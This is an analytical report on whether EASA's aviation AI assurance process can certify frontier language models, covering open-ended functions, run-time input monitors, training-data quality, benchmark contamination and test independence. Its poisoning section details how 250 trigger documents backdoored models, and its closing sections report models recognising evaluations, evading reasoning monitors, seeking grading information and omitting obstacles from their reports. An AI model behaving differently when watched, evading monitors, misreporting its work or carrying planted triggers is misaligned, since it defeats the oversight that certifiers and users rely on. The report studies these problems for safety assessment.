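Another advantage of physical parameters is that small changes in them usually have small effects. EASA defines a stable model as one for which ‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, so nearby inputs give nearby outputs. A slightly brighter image of a runway should give almost the same corner positions. Similar wording is a poor guide to which answers should be similar, since "cleared to land" and "not cleared to land" differ by one word but require opposite actions. Testing one message therefore reveals less about similarly worded messages than testing one image reveals about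 similar images.

The method that Stefani and colleagues used would not make such an ODD workable, because it excludes purely categorical parameters, such as topic, unless engineers can map them onto an ordered scale. No law comparable to the limit on closing speed prevents a conversation about medicine from turning into one about poisons.

An ODD needs parameters that separate easy conditions from hard ones and safe conditions from dangerous ones, and a general assistant has no short list of such parameters. A developer could formally define the ODD as every sequence of tokens up to the model's maximum length. This definition would cover every input the model accepts, and a program could check it instantly. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would include 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens alone, and knowing that a request is one of them gives no reason to trust the answer.

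### The argument from open-endedness

These difficulties support a more general argument that the W cannot even start for a frontier model:

1. The W-shaped process needs requirements.
2. Requirements need an intended function.
3. A frontier model has no closed intended function, meaning one whose tasks and acceptable results somebody could set out in advance.
4. The later steps therefore have nothing to verify against.

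The process depends largely on requirements, because most of its tests compare the model with them. Some work, such as version control of the data and the model, could go ahead without an intended function. Even the stability tests, which look independent of purpose, need disturbances that represent the ODD and a decision about how much change in the output is acceptable.

Some requirements can be written without an intended function. A developer can require a response within two seconds, or forbid the model to reveal one customer's data to another, without knowing what customers want from the model. But these requirements would not be enough for aviation. Engineers cannot set an assurance level without an intended function, because a wrong answer about fuel could be trivial in a quiz but catastrophic in a cockpit.

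Whether a frontier model has a closed function depends on what counts as its function. Pretraining has an exact objective, predicting the next token, but no pilot or mechanic relies on a model for that. "Respond helpfully to any request" is closer to what users want, but nobody can list the tasks it covers or the acceptable results. General-purpose components can be acceptable in aircraft, which already carry processors whose makers do not know which programs they will run. But a processor's manual defines what each instruction must do, so engineers can test the instructions and build on them. Language models have no equivalent set of small operations with specified results.

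For a frontier model considered alone, the W-shaped process could support a few general requirements, but not the claim that the model performs its intended function. The process may still work for some systems that contain such a model.

### Specifying the deployment

The most effective reply is to write requirements for each deployment and none for the general model. This fits EASA's terms, in which an AI/ML constituent supports one function of a subsystem. One use case in Issue 02 is a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot can accept or correct. An applicant could build this on a language model that reads a transcript of the controller's instruction and returns either a frequency or "none".

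The function is then closed, and every transcript has a correct result that an annotator can mark. The ODD might cover the region, the transcription error rate, the number of instructions in a message and how far the controller departs from standard phrases. Some novelty would remain, but engineers could divide these parameters, collect data for them and test them in pairs. The model's ability to write poetry would be irrelevant to the requirement but not to the safety case, because the applicant would also have to address the model's unused functions.

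Evidence gathered for one deployment may not apply to another. EASA warns that a model reused for a different task or ODD can give inaccurate results, and RU-01 requires the applicant to assess whether the intended behaviour and the ODDs are compatible. A supplier with twenty uses for one model could need twenty ODDs and twenty test sets.

More ambitious uses are also harder to narrow. EASA's example of human-AI collaboration is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot and discusses changes of plan in natural language. Its goals may be well defined, but the pilot can say anything to it, and an emergency may require a conversation that nobody foresaw. Unlike a frequency reader, a virtual co-pilot might need a frontier model, and its developer would then face much of the original problem again.

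### Specifying what must not happen

Developers could also specify prohibited behaviour instead of wanted behaviour. A prohibition can apply to every request, so its author does not need to list the model's tasks or the right answers. Some developers already publish model constitutions, which could partly serve as requirements of this kind.

Some prohibitions are also easy to enforce outside the model. A conventional program can compare a suggested frequency with the published list and block anything that is not on it. The evidence for that requirement then comes mainly from conventional code, so the applicant can use the ordinary V-shaped process. This works only for outputs that a program can check. Enforcing a rule against misleading the pilot requires understanding the situation, and checking the published list would not catch a valid frequency chosen for the wrong sector.

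If the developer has to test the model itself, it again needs a defined domain. After n independent tests without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a violation support an upper limit of 0.1%. That limit applies only to requests drawn from the same mix as the tests. At a million requests a day, a rate within that limit could still mean up to 1,000 violations daily.

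Prohibitions also do not require the model to be useful. A model that refuses every request breaks none of these rules and performs no function. That may be acceptable in an optional aid, since the pilot can carry on without it, but it would be dangerous in a system the crew depends on, where not responding is a failure. Prohibitions are worth adding to a specified function, but they cannot replace it.

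### Checking inputs at run time

The remaining option is to leave the model general and stop it from answering when the input is unfamiliar. EASA's EXP-05 already requires something similar of narrow systems, which must be able to monitor whether their inputs are within the ODD in both range and distribution.

Range checks are ordinary programming. To check the distribution, engineers usually score each input by its similarity to reference data, for instance by its distance from known examples in the model's internal representation, and reject inputs beyond a threshold. A stricter threshold misses fewer out-of-distribution inputs but raises more false alarms.

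Suppose one request in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 that are outside the domain and reject 4,995 legitimate ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and pilots might soon learn to ignore them.

It is also unclear which reference data to use for a general assistant. Compared with a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, most requests would look familiar, including many that the model gets wrong. "Unfamiliar" has a useful meaning when requests are compared with the records of one deployment, and a frequency reader could then reasonably reject a request for medical advice, but this requires specifying the deployment first.

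Even a good detector measures resemblance, not correctness or safety. A poisoner and a nurse can ask a question in the same words, so a detector that sees only the text must give both the same score. Internal representations can also mislead. Stefani and colleagues point out that a model may place inputs with different meanings close together and similar inputs far apart.

EASA does not specify a method or acceptable error rates for EXP-05, so an applicant would have to measure both kinds of error on its own traffic. MLEAP's poor results with speech data are a reason for caution about language, but they do not show whether a live monitor could work in a narrow language task.

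### EASA's position on general systems

EASA has moved towards allowing language models but still requires a bounded function. The rules it proposed in November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* lists generative AI among the planned extensions. EASA does not mention language models in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03.

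According to the draft, as quoted by mefby, artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft covers language models as "artificial narrow intelligence", EASA's term for systems with specific jobs. Off-the-shelf language models may be included under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance.

These positions are compatible if "narrow" describes the job and not the model's abilities. A frontier model used only to extract radio frequencies would then be part of a narrow system, while the same model offered as an all-purpose cockpit adviser would have no specific job to certify. If EASA instead judged generality by the model's abilities, even the frequency extractor might be excluded. The opening for off-the-shelf language models suggests the first reading, under which the applicant would have to define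 a job narrow enough to test.

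## Completeness, quality and traceability of training data

After defining the system's job and ODD, an applicant needs data that matches them. In the W-shaped process, examples largely replace the detailed requirements a programmer would work from, so a gap in the data can become a gap in the system's behaviour. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data sets, and whether they are representative. A team working with runway images can answer all of these questions. A frontier model developer can document its pretraining corpus better than the size of the corpus suggests, but cannot show that it is representative.

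### The data quality requirements

The applicant writes data quality requirements under DA-04 and verifies the data against them throughout data management under DM-07. The main requirements are below, with examples for a landing camera and for web text.

| Requirement | Meaning | Landing camera | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data suit the intended use and are current enough for it | Daytime approaches to hard runways | No single use to compare with |
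| Origin | The applicant can determine where the data came from | Flight, camera and date | A web address, often with no known author |
| Annotation | Labels follow written rules that the applicant reviews | Four marked runway corners | No human labels |
| Accuracy | Values agree with the true ones | Marks lie close to the real corners | Text may be false, fictional or outdated |
| Integrity | The data have not changed or gone missing since collection | Image files match the stored originals | The same check works |
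| Completeness | The data sufficiently cover the ODD | Images from every range of altitude and weather | No useful ODD to cover |
| Representativeness | Key characteristics have the same distribution as in operation | The share of evening approaches matches real traffic | Nobody knows the future mix of requests |
| Traceability | Engineers can follow the data through every processing step | From raw frame to cropped image | From crawled page to tokens |

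Accuracy can be hard to verify even for sensor data. EASA uses "inlier" for a wrong value that lies within the permitted range, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit among others in Celsius. Web text contains many similar errors. A sentence that gives a drug dose in the wrong unit is as fluent as a correct one, and a range check won't find the mistake.

If the data come from outside, EASA allows an applicant to treat a later stage of the pipeline as their origin, provided the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point. A developer could name a dated web archive as the origin, but it could explain little about earlier management, because nobody was managing those pages as a data set before a crawler collected them.

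### How the suggested checks work

For a single measurable parameter, EASA suggests standard goodness-of-fit tests. Suppose 30% of the approaches that a landing aid will support take place in the morning, 40% around midday and 30% in the evening. A team has recorded 1,000 approaches, of which 330, 450 and 220 fall in those periods. The chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected:

30² ÷ 300 + 50² ÷ 400 + 80² ÷ 300 ≈ 30.6

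With three categories, chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time. The recordings are therefore not representative, mainly because they include too few evening approaches. For a continuous parameter such as altitude, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the reference. At the same 5% level, the data fail the test if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of independent samples.

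Images and text have too many dimensions for these tests, so EASA lists other methods:

- Principal component analysis projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that engineers can plot them. Dense clusters or empty areas may mean that the data are incomplete.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable the contents of a sample are. A region of high entropy may be so complex that the data set has too few examples of it.
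- Similarity analysis compares two data sets sample by sample, for example to check whether the training set resembles the test set.
- A distribution discriminator, described earlier, needs examples from inside and outside the intended distribution, but no labels on their contents.

These checks can conflict. An ideal principal component plot is evenly filled, but real traffic is not evenly spread, so a representative data set should have clusters. An expert has to decide which clusters to keep. Galibert and colleagues proposed guiding that decision with the ODD, which lets engineers specify the data in advance, and with the trained model's mistakes, which engineers can use to identify what data to add or rebalance.

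### Is pretraining supervised or unsupervised?

Issue 02 has two versions of the labelling objective. DM-02-SL, for supervised learning, covers the labels in the whole data set. DM-02-UL, for unsupervised learning, covers only the test set, because the rest has no labels.

Pretraining shares features with both supervised and unsupervised learning. Its data are unlabelled, but its cost function fits EASA's description of supervised learning because it measures the difference between the model's output and an expected one. EASA describes the cost function in unsupervised learning as indicating only whether the model has converged to a stable solution.

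EASA allows automated annotation, so an applicant could argue that pretraining is supervised learning in which software labels the text by using each next token as the target. The applicant would then meet DM-02-SL almost perfectly but learn nothing from doing so, because the next token records only what somebody typed and counts as a "correct" label even if the sentence is false. A runway label, by comparison, records an annotator's judgement about the world, which a reviewer can dispute.

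It is therefore more sensible to treat pretraining as unsupervised and apply DM-02-UL. The developer would leave the corpus unlabelled and annotate a test set for the intended task, such as transcripts marked with the correct radio frequency. Applicants may prefer to treat pretraining as supervised, since EASA initially restricts unsupervised models to less critical uses.

In later training stages, fine-tuning demonstrations and raters' preferences are labels, so DM-02-SL fits both, although two raters can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken. The reinforcement learning that follows uses rewards, and Issue 02 has no labelling objective for them. EASA recognises that developers can combine supervised and unsupervised learning, but does not explain how to divide the labelling objectives between stages. Applying each objective to the stage it fits seems the only workable answer.

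### What automation makes affordable

CM-01 puts the collected data, all three data sets and the tools that transform them under configuration management. The developer must identify each version, control changes, archive the data and be able to reproduce them. EASA also expects the applicant to trace each data set back to its source through any intermediate versions and to show that every operation on it is reproducible.

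Much of this requires little computation or storage, even for a corpus as large as DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus contains 14.8 billion documents. A cryptographic hash reduces each document to a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any character does. The fingerprints would take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Software can then hash the fingerprints in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one fingerprint represents the whole corpus. With that final fingerprint and 34 intermediate hashes, an inspector could confirm that a particular document belongs to the frozen version.

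For each fingerprint, the developer can record the page's address, the collection date and the version of every filter the page passed. Archiving the pages is harder, partly because of the storage required but mainly because some contain personal data. If the developer must delete a page at someone's request, it may no longer be able to reproduce the exact corpus.

Automated steps can also have known error rates. MinHash, a common method of finding near-duplicates, breaks documents into short runs of words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. The software computes many signatures for each document, and each signature matches between two documents with probability s. Suppose it arranges 112 signatures in 14 groups of eight and flags a pair of documents if every signature in at least one group matches.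 The probability of flagging the pair is then

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and more than 99.9% for s = 0.9. A regulator could verify these rates on a sample without reading the corpus.

Operations that use a language model are harder to reproduce. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, includes prompts for rewriting scientific documents as lectures or multiple-choice exams. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, the same prompt may produce a different lecture the next time. The developer can make the data recoverable by storing the output along with the prompt and the model version. The lecture prompt includes an instruction to keep all technical terms and numerical data, but somebody still has to check whether the model kept the numbers.

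EASA allows synthetic data where real data are incomplete, and mentions simulations and "digital twins" as sources. Engineers can check a simulated landing against the physics of flight, but they have no similar standard for an essay written by a model. The essay's origin therefore includes the model that wrote it and that model's training data.

### No reference distribution for "all text"

A goodness-of-fit test for representativeness needs a reference distribution, and more computing power does not provide one. For a landing aid, the reference could be a year of traffic at the airports it will serve. For a general model, it might be the public web, everything people have ever written, or every request that users will make. The web is the easiest of these to sample, but people do not write requests the way they write web pages. Future requests come closest to what EASA means by operation,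 but they depend on the product and on what users discover it can do.

Developers choose their own mixture of text rather than trying to match the web, and they can judge a mixture by how well models trained on it perform. In MLEAP's terms, they have feedback from the trained model but no ODD to specify the data beforehand. EASA warns against justifying a choice after the fact, and wants applicants to set requirements before selecting a method of checking representativeness. A developer who defines the right mixture as whichever one produced the best model is setting the requirement after seeing the results.

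A discriminator trained to separate good pages from ordinary ones has the same problem when used as a filter, because its scores measure how similar a page is to the examples the developer chose as good.

Size also makes goodness-of-fit tests less useful. With 14.8 billion independent documents, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would reject the corpus if its distribution of document lengths differed from the reference by more than about one part in 90,000. Practically any real corpus would fail, and the failure would not show whether the difference mattered. The test also assumes that documents are independent, and web pages are not, because people copy and quote each other.

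Human inspection works well for common properties. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share of spam to within about one percentage point, however large the corpus is. But a sample of that size will probably contain no rare documents, so inspectors would miss them.

### How little bad data it takes

Rare documents would matter less if a model's behaviour depended only on the bulk of its data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger corpus dilutes the effect of poisoned documents. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

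They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

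One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. EASA's example of poisoning, in which an attacker "massively" mislabels helicopters as aircraft, suggests tampering on a much larger scale.

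None of the statistical checks above would reliably find so few documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest model's corpus had about 260 million documents. Adding 250 more can shift any distribution by at most about one part in a million, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold for a corpus of that size is nearly 90 times larger. An entropy check would flag these documents because random tokens are about as unpredictable as text can be, but an engineer who took high entropy as a sign of too few examples would add more like them. A subtler attack could also avoid random tokens.

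Hashing would not help either, because it would preserve whatever the crawler found. EASA treats poisoning as a security threat and describes it as "unauthorised alterations" of the data sets. That description fits a company's private image archive, but a website's owner is authorised to change its pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

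The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, 13 billion parameters is small for 2026, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

Later results suggest that more complicated behaviour needs more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a success rate of zero after post-training in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These were single runs on small models. When the share of poison was hundreds of times higher, at 0.1% of the corpus, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts in about a fifth of cases after post-training. It almost never worked directly after pretraining.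 If that pattern holds more widely, a developer could test the base model, find nothing and still have a backdoor in the final product.

The figure of 250 is therefore not universal, but a corpus can still meet every requirement that is practical to check and produce a model with a serious hidden fault. Data that are good in EASA's sense make good behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it.

### Filtering, and the smaller data sets

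Selecting data can also keep a model from learning unwanted abilities. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This supports EASA's emphasis on data, because teaching a model something it never learned should be harder than undoing its training to refuse.

An applicant would still need evidence about the filter. Suppose 0.1% of 14.8 billion documents contain hazardous knowledge, and a filter removes 99% of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would leave 148,000 hazardous documents in the corpus and discard about 148 million harmless ones. Whether the remaining hazardous documents are enough to teach the model something dangerous depends on how the model learns, which the filter's error rates don't measure. A model with a search tool may also find documents on subjects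 missing from its training data.

The data objectives are much easier to apply to post-training because the datasets are smaller. If 250 items in a dataset of N items are poisoned, a random sample must contain about 3N/250 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item. The reading times below assume three minutes per item.

| Data set | Items | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
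| DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set | 1.5 million | 18,000 | About half a working year |
| Corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model | 260 million (estimated) | 3.1 million | About 85 working years |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus | 14.8 billion (estimated) | 178 million | Nearly 5,000 working years |

A small team could review the fine-tuning sample in a few months, but it would also have to recognise the poisoned item. The effort is worthwhile because fine-tuning is vulnerable to poisoning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and performed about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

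The applicant with a radio frequency reader could therefore do most of what EASA wants for the data it collects itself. It could compare the mix of accents, airports and message types with real traffic, have annotators mark every frequency, and keep the data under version control. But the model would still have been pretrained on a corpus with good records of where the text came from and little evidence about what the model learned from it. Tests of the finished model would have to supply that evidence, and a test set drawn from ordinary radio traffic is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

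## Independence of test data and benchmark contamination

Testing the finished model can make up for a poorly understood corpus only if the corpus does not contain the tests. DM-06 requires the training, validation and test sets to meet the applicant's own requirements for independence. For safety-related uses, EASA's means of compliance for DM-07 adds that the test set should share no data point with the other two.

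EASA expects applicants to keep test data strictly independent of training data at high levels of criticality, but might accept some overlap at low ones. If a share c of the test items also appeared in training, and the model gets all of those right, the measured error rate is (1 − c)e, where e is the true error rate. With 5% overlap, a true error rate of 2% looks like 1.9%, which hardly matters for a low-criticality aid, but with 90% overlap it looks like 0.2%. Accepting overlap is therefore safe only if the applicant knows roughly how large c is, and the developer of a frontier model usually does not.

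### What independence has to cover

In its glossary, EASA calls two data sets independent if they have no data in common and "a certain level of statistical independence", without specifying the level. Together with EASA's warning about reusing a test set after a failed test, this definition combines three protections:

- **Separate items.** No test item appears in the training or validation data.
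- **Separate sources.** Test items do not come from the same recording or document as training items, and are not reworded copies of them.
- **No feedback.** Nobody uses test results to choose between designs.

Daedalean took steps towards all three protections with its landing camera, but a team can easily have one without the others. For example, two successive frames from one landing approach are separate items but come from the same source. A team that tries forty models on entirely new images and keeps the best has still used the test data to choose its design.

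EASA's means of compliance explain independence as having no data point in common. This is the easiest protection to check and the weakest, and for text it is unclear what counts as a data point. In an image set it is a picture, but in a pretraining corpus it could be a document, a paragraph or a token. If it is a document, a web page that reproduces an entire exam is a different data point from every question in the exam, so the exam would count as independent of a corpus that contains the page.

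When a model is pretrained on web-scale data, it is hard to guarantee that the test items and their sources are separate from the training data. Developers mostly compare their models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions scored in a standard way. Many benchmarks are public, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new ones into repositories, discussion forums and derived data sets. A developer that excludes the original file may still collect the copies. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data is called benchmark contamination.

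Public leaderboards undermine the protection against test results influencing development, even if no test item leaks. On a 500-question benchmark, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tries 20 equally good variants whose errors are independent, the best will on average score about 3.3 points above its true accuracy by luck. Real variants share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but developers may spend years choosing data and training methods by the same public scores.

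### What audits have found

One way to measure contamination is to compare models' scores on an existing test with their scores on a new test written to match it. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of the GSM8K benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did systematically worse, but many of the strongest models of the time showed little difference. This method measures the effect of contamination on scores without access to the training data, but any difference in difficulty between the two tests can be mistaken for contamination.

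Auditors can also look for copies of the questions. In an audit of six models, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Reddy flagged 13.8% of them by matching their wording, and estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. This estimate is plausible because the formula above gives a gain of up to 4.1 points at a true accuracy of 70%. The results for single subjects are much less reliable because the sample averaged nine questions per subject. The 66.7% rate in philosophy, for example, may mean six questions out of nine.

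The most consequential audit concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. In each task, a model changes code to solve a described problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same.

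OpenAI had first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

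This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many, or how much that raised their scores. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). GPT-5.2 may have solved some of these tasks by guessing.

Faulty tests made the contamination worse. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. A correct solution can fail such a test by using a different name, which gives an advantage to models that have memorized the original fix.

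OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found less contamination there, but later withdrew the recommendation because too many of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated the share at about 30%. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. An aviation assessor might accept a test set like this as independent and still reject it under DM-02, because its "labels", the hidden tests, are often wrong.

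### What the filters miss

A developer with access to the corpus can search it for test items. An exact-match filter looks for a run of words, perhaps 13, that a test item shares with a training document. Its matches are easy to verify, but it misses reworded items. "Speedbird 214, contact Approach on 119.725" and "BAW214, call Approach, one one nine decimal seven two five" are the same instruction, yet they have no two consecutive words in common. Both are also too short for a 13-word match. A filter that looked for three-word runs would flag a large share of all radio messages, because so many contain standard phrases such as "contact Approach on".

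The near-duplicate filters that developers use to clean a corpus are no substitute for a contamination check, because they compare whole documents. A 50-word test question copied exactly into a 1,000-word page makes up only about 5% of the page. With the MinHash settings described earlier, the chance of flagging that pair is less than one in a billion.

Similarity filters convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and flag pairs whose embeddings are close. They catch many paraphrases and translations, but produce too many false alarms at this scale. Checking 500 test items against 14.8 billion documents takes 7.4 trillion comparisons. If one unrelated pair in a million exceeds the threshold, reviewers have 7.4 million false alarms to examine, or about 200 working years at three minutes each. Reviewers also cannot tell from similarity alone whether one text gives away the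 answer to another. For example, two radio instructions that differ only in the frequency have close embeddings, but neither contains the other's answer.

Paraphrased test questions that contamination checks miss can inflate benchmark scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it matched the much larger GPT-4 on the same benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) concludes more broadly that benchmarks with this kind of contamination measure shallow generalization.

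An applicant that buys a model usually cannot search its training corpus and can only run a "black-box" audit. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) examines this kind of audit, which looks for contamination in the model's responses. If a model recites a test item, the item was almost certainly in its training data, but it may have been there even if the model fails to recite it. The audit can therefore disprove independence but not establish it, so the applicant has to rely on how and when the test was made.

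### Private and fresh tests

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test private | Crawlers cannot collect the questions or answers | Publication ends the protection, as can sending the questions to a service that stores them |
| Use material dated after the training cut-off | The exact items cannot be in the corpus | New items may repeat old material, and further training moves the cut-off |
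| Renew the test continually | Leaks and tuning have less time to affect scores | Editions differ in difficulty, and reviewers must check each one |

Some evaluators combine these remedies. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares twenty models on questions about annual reports, and the questions' author kept them off the public web until publication. It also compares models with different training cut-offs, because a leak should favour those trained later. That check is suggestive at best, since later models also tend to be better. Companies usually publish their annual reports, so the questions were probably better protected than the reports themselves.

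A model with a search tool can still find a published answer during the test. DM-06 does not cover this "search-time" contamination because it applies only to how the applicant divides its own data. The remedy is to block or record searches during testing.

For one defined deployment, an aviation assessor could reasonably accept a private test recorded after the model is final. The applicant with the radio frequency reader could fix the model version, then record new traffic at the airports it will serve and have annotators mark the correct frequencies. Many phrases would also appear in older traffic, but pilots will hear those same phrases in operation. The recordings would come from real use, which EASA prefers for test data. A public benchmark that changes every month would be less suitable because the applicant needs archived evidence about a particular version of the system.

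The model's supplier should not hold the test data. EASA's general definition of independence in assurance is a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation, so a separate verification team at the applicant or an outside laboratory could hold the data. EASA does not require the authority to hold them. Buying a model helps keep the test data independent, because the supplier finished training it without seeing the applicant's recordings. The applicant would lose that advantage if it tested a hosted model and the supplier kept the inputs for later training. To prevent this, the applicant could run its own copy or forbid such use by contract.

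Whoever holds the data should also log every test run and tell the developers little more than whether the model passed. Detailed results would help them fix faults but would also turn the test set into a validation set. After a failed test, the applicant may therefore need a new set large enough to support the claimed error rate. These requirements are manageable for a frequency reader. For a general assistant, keeping the test private doesn't solve the earlier problem that nobody can define a representative set of requests.

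### When the model recognises a test

A test set can meet all of these conditions and still be recognisable as a test. An artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule may be enough for a capable model to detect that it is being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, its scores are a poor guide to its behaviour in service.

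Signs that models can tell when they are being tested have been common for at least a year. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, cited the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report released with the model, as saying that it often recognised tests. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of that model's samples at high reasoning effort.

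Less than a week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to a July incident in which agents under evaluation had sought information about their grading. The card has a category for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting such passages misses any awareness that the model does not write down.

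OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The improvement may be real, or the model may have recognised more of the simulations. However, in two other tests it failed more often to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, which counts against the idea that it simply behaves well whenever it notices a test.

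Like overlap, recognition can distort a result. If a model recognises a fraction a of the tests as tests and never misbehaves in them, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be (1 − a) times its true rate. If a is 41.1%, the true rate would be about 1.7 times the measured one. This is an illustration, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. The distortion could be far worse if the model recognises almost every scenario designed to tempt it, since those tests matter most for this purpose.

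EASA's independence rule has no provision for a model that detects tests and behaves differently in them, because the rule compares data sets with each other and assumes that the model gives similar outputs for similar inputs. That assumption is sensible for a runway detector, since there is no apparent reason it would respond differently to a test image than to the same view in flight. Ordinary software can also detect tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests, but somebody has to write code for it, which traceability should expose. A neural network has no such line of code for a reviewer to find.

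Two existing objectives could be extended to cover the problem. Under DM-07, an applicant could train a discriminator to separate test inputs from operational ones, and ask the model to do the same. If both do no better than chance, the test is probably hard to recognise as a test. Under LM-13, which already includes adversarial cases, the applicant could run each scenario with and without hints that it is a test and measure how much the behaviour changes. EASA requires neither check in Issue 02, and the second could miss a model that recognises both versions as tests.

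Testing on real operations may be more effective. A system can run in the background during ordinary flights, with its output recorded but hidden from the crew, so that it receives the same inputs as it would in service. In a related approach, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Background running would work well for the frequency reader, because each input is a short transcript with little to suggest a test. It would help less with testing how a virtual co-pilot handles emergencies, because real emergencies are too rare to supply enough data. The developer would have to stage them, and a capable model might detect that they were staged.

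## Generalisation bounds

Even a clean test set that the model does not recognise contains a limited number of cases, so an applicant also has to show how far the test results carry over to untested inputs. EASA's objective LM-04 requires the applicant to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" before training, and LM-14 requires it to verify them on the test set. These bounds are the closest thing in the W-shaped process to a mathematical guarantee of performance. Applicants can calculate them for frontier models, but the results are either too loose to be useful or apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

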